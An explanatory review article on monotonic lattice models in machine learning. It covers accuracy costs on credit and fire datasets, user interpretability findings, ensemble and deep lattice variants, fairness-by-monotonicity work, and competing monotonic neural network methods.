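| Dataset | Training examples | Constrained features | AUC loss, correct direction | AUC loss, wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
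| German Credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | −0.5% to 1.1% | 2.5% |
| Polish Bankruptcy | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.0% to 2.9% | about 4% |
| Taiwan Credit | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 0.8% to 1.2% | 5.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.1% to 0.2% | 21.2% |
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.0% to 0.1% | 9.7% |

The constraints barely reduced predictive performance on the two largest datasets. German Credit, the smallest, does not fit a simple rule that smaller datasets lose more performance, but its 300 test cases leave a wide margin of error. Koklev suggests that the number of constrained features relative to the amount of data may matter more than dataset size alone. This would explain the Polish figures, though five datasets are too few to establish it.

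AUC can also understate the loss in accuracy, because it depends only on the order of the predictions. On the Polish data, the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcomes, got worse by about 13%. That would matter to a bank that uses the probabilities to set prices.

With XGBoost, the average loss was 0.9% for constraints in the correct direction and 8.6% for reversed ones, so a constraint that causes little loss is more likely to be correct. This check is weaker on the Polish data, where the reversed constraints caused only about 1.6 times as much loss as the correct ones.

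By these standards, the 2016 results on small datasets look favourable. Business matching and the rendering classifier are closest to the Polish case, with 8,000 and 20,000 training examples and constraints on most of their features, yet the constrained tables matched or beat the forests. This may be because a large unconstrained table overfits more easily than well-tuned boosted trees, and so benefits more from constraints. If so, the 2016 figures are a poor guide to how much constraints reduce accuracy in other kinds of model.

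Kriuk (2026), in *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap*, proved a limit on the cost that applies to any type of model able to ignore a feature. If a model ignores a feature, its output stays flat as that feature changes, which satisfies a monotonicity constraint in either direction. In a lattice, this means equal entries along every edge for that feature. The constrained models therefore include all those that ignore the constrained features, and the best constrained model must be at least as good as the best model without those features. In symbols,

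0 ≤ cost of the constraint ≤ cost of dropping the constrained features.

Both inequalities hold for the best possible model of each kind, but models trained on limited data can violate either one. In business matching, for example, the constrained table beat the unconstrained one.

Kriuk applied the bound to 26,681 records of fires in Eurasia, sorted into three ordered classes from controlled burns to wildfires. He constrained four weather features: temperature, humidity, wind and precipitation. He evaluated the model by macro-F1, which combines how completely and how precisely the model identifies each class into a score, then averages the scores so that rare classes count as much as common ones. A model that always predicts the most common class would get 0.313.

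The constraints lowered macro-F1 by 0.047 (from 0.832 to 0.784) when the model also had latitude and longitude as unconstrained inputs, and by 0.347 (from 0.736 to 0.389) when it didn't. The constraints and the data were the same in both cases. Location made the constraints look less harmful because it carries much of the same information as the weather, so the model could do without the weather features. Dropping the weather features would have lowered macro-F1 by only 0.129 when location was available.

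The small losses of accuracy in the 2016 studies are fairly good evidence that the constraints, as a set, suited the data. A loss can also be small because the model did not need the constrained features, but that explanation does not fit these studies well. In ad–query scoring and video ranking, every feature was constrained, so dropping them would have left no inputs. The rendering classifier had one unconstrained feature, which could take only two values, and business matching had two unconstrained features. The evidence for any single constraint is weaker, because a wrong constraint on one feature may reduce accuracy only slightly when the others carry similar information. Gupta and colleagues do not report what happens when they drop a constrained feature, which would have helped to settle this.

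How much the constraints lower the score also depends on the test data. The figures of 0.047 and 0.347 come from random splits of the fire records. When Kriuk tested the model with location on two-degree blocks that it had not trained on, the constraints lowered its score by only 0.018. With ten-degree blocks, the constrained model scored 0.014 higher than the unconstrained one. He considers differences below 0.022 too small to interpret in his experiments, so neither result shows that the constraints had no effect or helped.

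The YouTube figure has the same limitation. Gupta and colleagues split the click data at random, and they acknowledge that some users and videos probably appear in both the training and test data. They measured the 0.5% loss in accuracy from the constraints on videos that the old system already favoured, so it cannot be used to predict the loss across all of YouTube, where the constrained models did better in live experiments.

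## Interpretability in practice, and what later work kept or replaced

Gupta and colleagues' claim of transparency means both that users know the direction of every constrained effect in advance and that they can read the table entries. A model can have either property without the other. For example, a monotonic neural network with a million weights has known directions, but its parameters are unreadable. An unconstrained table with four entries is easy to read, but its output may move in the wrong direction when an input changes.

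### What users looked at

Gupta and colleagues worked with around 50 users on about a dozen problems, all with fairly few, meaningful features. They report that knowing the direction of the monotonic features' effects helped users feel that they understood the model and could predict its behaviour better than that of a comparable unconstrained one. Some users worried about "unknown unknowns", which accuracy on a test set cannot rule out, and the monotonicity guarantee gave them more confidence.

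Monotonicity also made debugging easier. A sensitivity plot shows how the output for one example changes as one feature varies and the rest stay fixed. In Gupta and colleagues' plot, the feature's value is 0.67 and would have to reach 0.84 to change the classifier's decision. Because the curve never falls, every value above 0.84 gives the same decision, whereas an unconstrained curve could cross the decision threshold several times.

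The authors had also expected users to find the parameters readable, which they call "half-right". Users often checked the calibrators, which helped them find problems with features. They rarely looked at the table entries, which became less useful as the number of features grew. They preferred to study interactions through plots of the output over two features, or through individual examples. They compared two versions of a model by looking at cases that the versions scored differently, such as videos that a new ranking had promoted. Elsewhere, the authors suggest comparing the two tables entry by entry, but users seldom wanted to do this except with tiny models.

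The size of the tables probably explains much of this. With two grid points per feature, a 12-feature table has thousands of entries, and each describes a case in which all twelve features are at an extreme, which few real cases resemble. The twelve calibrators can be shown in twelve plots, but each plot shows only the shape of a feature's effect, since the size of the effect depends on the table.

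None of this comes from a controlled study. Gupta and colleagues had no comparison group and did not test users' understanding, so they can report that users felt able to predict the model's behavior but not that their predictions were correct. Their remark about the table entries is more convincing than the rest because it goes against what they had hoped to find.

The entries are easier to read when the tables are very small. Laub, Pho and Wong (2025), in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, built a model that adds up separate functions of one or two features each. Most of these functions are small neural networks, but the model uses a lattice where the price must rise or fall with a feature. They give four reasons for using lattices. A lattice is interpretable "at the parameter level", whereas users can understand a network's function only by plotting it.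 A lattice also guarantees monotonicity, allows other shape constraints, and can be trained by gradient descent alongside the networks.

They stop at two features because effects of three or more are hard to draw, so the model cannot express an interaction among three features. Each entry is now one term in a sum rather than the model's whole output. Their definition of an interpretable model does not require anyone to understand every parameter.

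### Larger models

Other researchers wanted more features. Canini, Cotter and colleagues, in *Fast and Flexible Monotonic Functions with Ensembles of Lattices*, published in 2016, got past the limit of about 20 by adding up many small tables:

F(x) = α₀ + Σ αₗ fₗ(x)

Each table fₗ uses only a few of the features. If every table is monotonic and no weight αₗ is negative, the sum is monotonic too. This condition is stricter than necessary, since the sum would still rise if one table fell while another rose faster.

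Features can interact only if they share a table. To group them, the Crystals algorithm trains a two-feature table on every pair of features and measures each table's torsion, the twist that the 2016 regularizer penalizes. It then tries to put both features of each high-torsion pair in the same table.

Canini and colleagues tested the method on Adult, a public dataset for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They used 29,307 training examples and constrained 4 of the 12 features.

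| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 90.56% | 85.21% |
| Unconstrained lattice | 86.34% | 84.96% |
| Monotonic lattice | 86.29% | 85.36% |
| Monotonic ensemble of 50 lattices | 86.25% | 85.53% |

The constraints made the single lattice slightly worse on the training data but 0.4 points better on the test data, as a useful regularizer should. That gain amounts to about 39 of the 9,769 people in the test set. Business matching had shown a similar gain, but only Google could check that result.

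On a Google problem with 54 features and 500,000 training examples, a random forest needed roughly ten times as much time and memory as the ensemble to make predictions.

Canini and colleagues also proved that an ensemble whose tables share their calibrators equals one large table over all the features. For a problem with 14 features, they merged 300 tables into one, which reduced the entries from 153,600 to 16,384 and made evaluation ten times faster. With 54 features, the merged table would need about 18 quadrillion entries. Users of the unmerged ensemble still know the direction of every constrained effect, but they cannot read the model's output from any single entry.

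Deep lattice networks lost more of the look-up table's readability. You et al. (2017) stacked calibrators, ensembles of lattices and layers that compute weighted sums. Each layer preserves the required monotonic directions, so the whole network does too. They reported state-of-the-art accuracy with six layers. But a table entry in an inner layer corresponds to a mixture of features, so it means little to a user.

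Google's open-source library, TensorFlow Lattice, implements single lattices, ensembles and the layers for deep networks. TensorFlow describes the library's introduction to lattices as a simplified version of the 2016 paper. Development has slowed. Version 2.1.1, released in July 2024, was still the latest on the package index conda-forge in March 2026, and TensorFlow's *Releases* lists only bug fixes for it. In *What's new in TensorFlow 2.21*, Google promises dependency updates and reviews of critical bug fixes for ten related projects, but Lattice is not among them. The library is still usable, but anyone starting a long-lived system on it should expect to do some of the maintenance.

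### From prior knowledge to ethics

Three of the four constraints on the Adult data kept predicted income from falling as education, working hours or capital gains rose. The fourth, which Canini and colleagues call "the gender wage gap", made the model give a man at least as high a chance of a high income as an otherwise identical woman. This is a reasonable use of prior knowledge if the model is only describing who earns what. But if a lender used the same model to set credit limits, the constraint would guarantee that no woman received a higher limit than an otherwise identical man.

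Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, used the same mathematics to enforce norms. Deontological ethics judges an action by rules rather than by its results. Wang and Gupta proposed two such rules for models that decide who receives a benefit: never penalize a good attribute, and favour the less fortunate when everything else is equal.

Wang and Gupta's main example predicts whether a law student will pass the bar exam from undergraduate grade average and score on the LSAT, the law-school admission test. Even with only two features and 19,064 students to train on, a neural network predicted that, among applicants with an LSAT score of 15, those with a grade average of 2.7 were more likely to pass than those with 3.5. Among applicants with an average of 2.5, it predicted a higher chance of passing for an LSAT score of 10 than for 15. Boosted trees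 made similar errors. Wang and Gupta attribute the errors to regions with few students, where the models may have fitted noise.

They then trained a sum of two calibrators, with no look-up table, and required both to be increasing. Its test accuracy was 94.97%, compared with 94.89% for the same model without constraints, 94.89% for the neural network and 94.80% for the trees. With the constraints, the model classified about four more test students correctly. Someone comparing these models only by accuracy would have had no reason to suspect that some were unfair.

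Enforcing a norm can reduce accuracy, particularly if the data reflect a bias that the norm forbids. In a second experiment, on 30,000 credit-card users in Taiwan, Wang and Gupta required that paying a bill earlier never raise the predicted risk of default. With all 24 features, test accuracy fell from 82.02% to 80.86%. They attributed this to chance because training accuracy hardly changed. But the drop means about 70 fewer correct predictions on the same 6,000 test users, which is a lot to attribute to chance without trying other splits of the data. Koklev also found a small loss on Taiwanese credit data.

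The rules protect individuals but do not by themselves produce equal outcomes for groups. In this invented example, a college's model scores poorer applicants 0.1 higher than richer ones with the same extracurricular record, and the scores and proportions are as follows.

| Applicants | Score, few activities | Score, many activities | Share with many | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer | 0.3 | 0.9 | 20% | 0.42 |
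| Richer | 0.2 | 0.8 | 70% | 0.62 |

The model favours the poorer of any two otherwise identical applicants, yet richer applicants score higher on average because more of them have many activities. This is Simpson's paradox. Wang and Gupta prove that the richer group's average is at most C times the poorer group's, where C is the largest ratio between the two groups' shares at any level of activity. Here C is 70/20, or 3.5, so the richer group's average can be at most 1.47. No score in the example exceeds 0.9, so the college learns nothing from this limit.

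In practice, the constraints can still narrow such gaps. In a test on 619,327 requests for school funding, Wang and Gupta required the model to favour poorer schools and projects that reached more students. With all 28 features, the largest gap in favour of richer schools fell from 0.75 to 0.26 percentage points, and test AUC stayed at 0.746. They also warned that other features can carry the same information as a sensitive one, and that the method does not apply directly to inputs with no natural order, such as photos or addresses.

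A college that wants equal average outcomes can impose that goal as a separate constraint. In a September 2017 talk, Gupta described constraints of this kind, such as one that equalizes acceptance rates in India and the United States. The source is Joho the Blog's *Maya Gupta on controlling machine learning*, a liveblog whose writer warns of bad paraphrasing. In that account, Gupta was optimistic about machine learning but said that "we need more work on the steering wheel", meaning controls that people can use.

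### The case for other methods

Critics of lattices accept the aim of guaranteeing the direction of each input's effect, but object to the size of the tables and the computation the projections require. *How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility? (2019)* instead trains an ordinary neural network with a penalty for slopes in the wrong direction. On the Adult dataset, a deep lattice network had a higher AUC than the penalized network (0.917 against 0.908). Unlike the penalized network, it was also fully monotonic, but it was about 17 times slower.

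In *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2020) added a guarantee to this approach by checking the network after training. They use an exact optimization method to search for the lowest slope anywhere in the input range. If they cannot confirm that this slope is at least zero, they multiply the weight of the penalty by ten and train again. They compared the resulting networks with lattice models and monotonic boosted trees from XGBoost.

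| Dataset | XGBoost | Lattice ensemble | Deep lattice network | Certified network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending), accuracy | 68.5% | 66.3% | 67.9% | 68.8% |
| Loan defaults, accuracy | 63.7% | 65.0% | 65.1% | 65.2% |
| Chest X-rays, accuracy | 64.4% | 65.3% | 65.4% | 66.3% |
| Blog comments, error (lower is better) | 0.176 | 0.164 | 0.161 | 0.158 |

The certified network came first on all four datasets, with between a quarter and three quarters as many parameters as the deep lattice network, but its lead in accuracy is less impressive. On loan defaults, the gap of 0.1 points is no larger than the variation between runs. On the X-rays, Liu and colleagues also trained the part of their network that processes the images, whereas the other methods used a fixed version of it. With that part fixed, the certified network scored 62.3%, below all three rivals in the table. The lattice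 models did better than XGBoost on three of the four datasets, so these results do not support replacing lattice models with boosted trees to improve accuracy.

*Hierarchical Lattice Layer for Partially Monotone Neural Networks* (Yanagisawa, Miyaguchi and Katsuki, 2022) kept the grid and removed the projections. Its method calculates each corner's value from the corners below it. In the business-matching table, the entries below (1, 1) are 0.5 and 0.3. The method takes the larger, 0.5, and moves a fraction of the way from there to 1, so a fraction of 0.2 gives 0.6. Since the fraction is always between 0 and 1, a corner's value cannot be lower than the values of the corners below it, whichever training algorithm is used.

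The grid covers only the constrained features, and a neural network calculates the fractions from the others. This makes the grid much smaller when few features have constraints. In their version of the Adult dataset, only 1 of 88 features did, so two grid points were enough. The method would not have shrunk the grid for video ranking, where every feature had a constraint. The corner values also change with the unconstrained features, so a user can no longer look them up as fixed numbers.

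Across 12 public datasets, the new layer predicted about as well as TensorFlow's lattices, and better on some. The main comparison left out calibrators, which had mattered in the 2016 paper. Where Yanagisawa and colleagues knew little about a dataset, they chose which features to constrain by looking at how an unconstrained network used them. Constraints chosen this way are adequate for comparing algorithms, but they do not express anyone's prior knowledge.

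### Lattices in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers on monotonic networks mostly treat lattices as an earlier approach. *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (2023) grouped deep lattice networks with designs that it mostly faulted as inflexible or needlessly complex. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, list deep lattice networks among the first attempts to guarantee monotonicity.

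Sartor and colleagues also weaken one of the original arguments for lattices, that a network with positive weights may need a hidden layer for every feature. They prove that three hidden layers, alternating between two kinds of activation function, are enough to fit any monotonic set of points with any number of features, without a look-up table or projections.

Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, count lattices as one of several families. Their network places a learned, increasing curve on every connection, and users can plot these curves much as Gupta's users plotted calibrators. On artificial functions of six features, the network's median squared error was 0.05, compared with 0.10 for the hierarchical lattice and 0.02 for the best competing model. They did not test the original calibrated lattice on these functions.

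Lattices still do well in some applications. Erdmann, Bentsen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting of non-parametric CDFs with Deep Lattice Networks*, use a lattice model to forecast sunlight at a Norwegian weather station for the next 36 hours. The user enters a probability, such as 90%, and the model returns the level that sunlight should stay below with that probability. The output has to increase with the probability entered, because the level for 90% can never be lower than the level for 50%. This constraint is true by definition, unlike a belief about car prices, which could be wrong.

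An unconstrained network broke the rule in about 3% of cases, while the deep lattice network never did. The deep lattice network's typical error was 43.3, against 42.6 for the unconstrained network, a difference within the variation between runs. It also had a lower error than a newer monotonic network (47.5) that had beaten deep lattice networks on other tasks. But it had more than twice as many parameters as that newer network and took over two seconds per prediction step on a laptop.

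Erdmann and colleagues used a PyTorch package, pytorch-lattice, instead of Google's library. Before the weather data reaches their lattices, another neural network compresses four days of measurements, with 246 features per hour, into 128 numbers that have no plain meaning. The researchers suggest that a model without this step could benefit from the lattice's explainability, since users could then plot how the output depends on each input.
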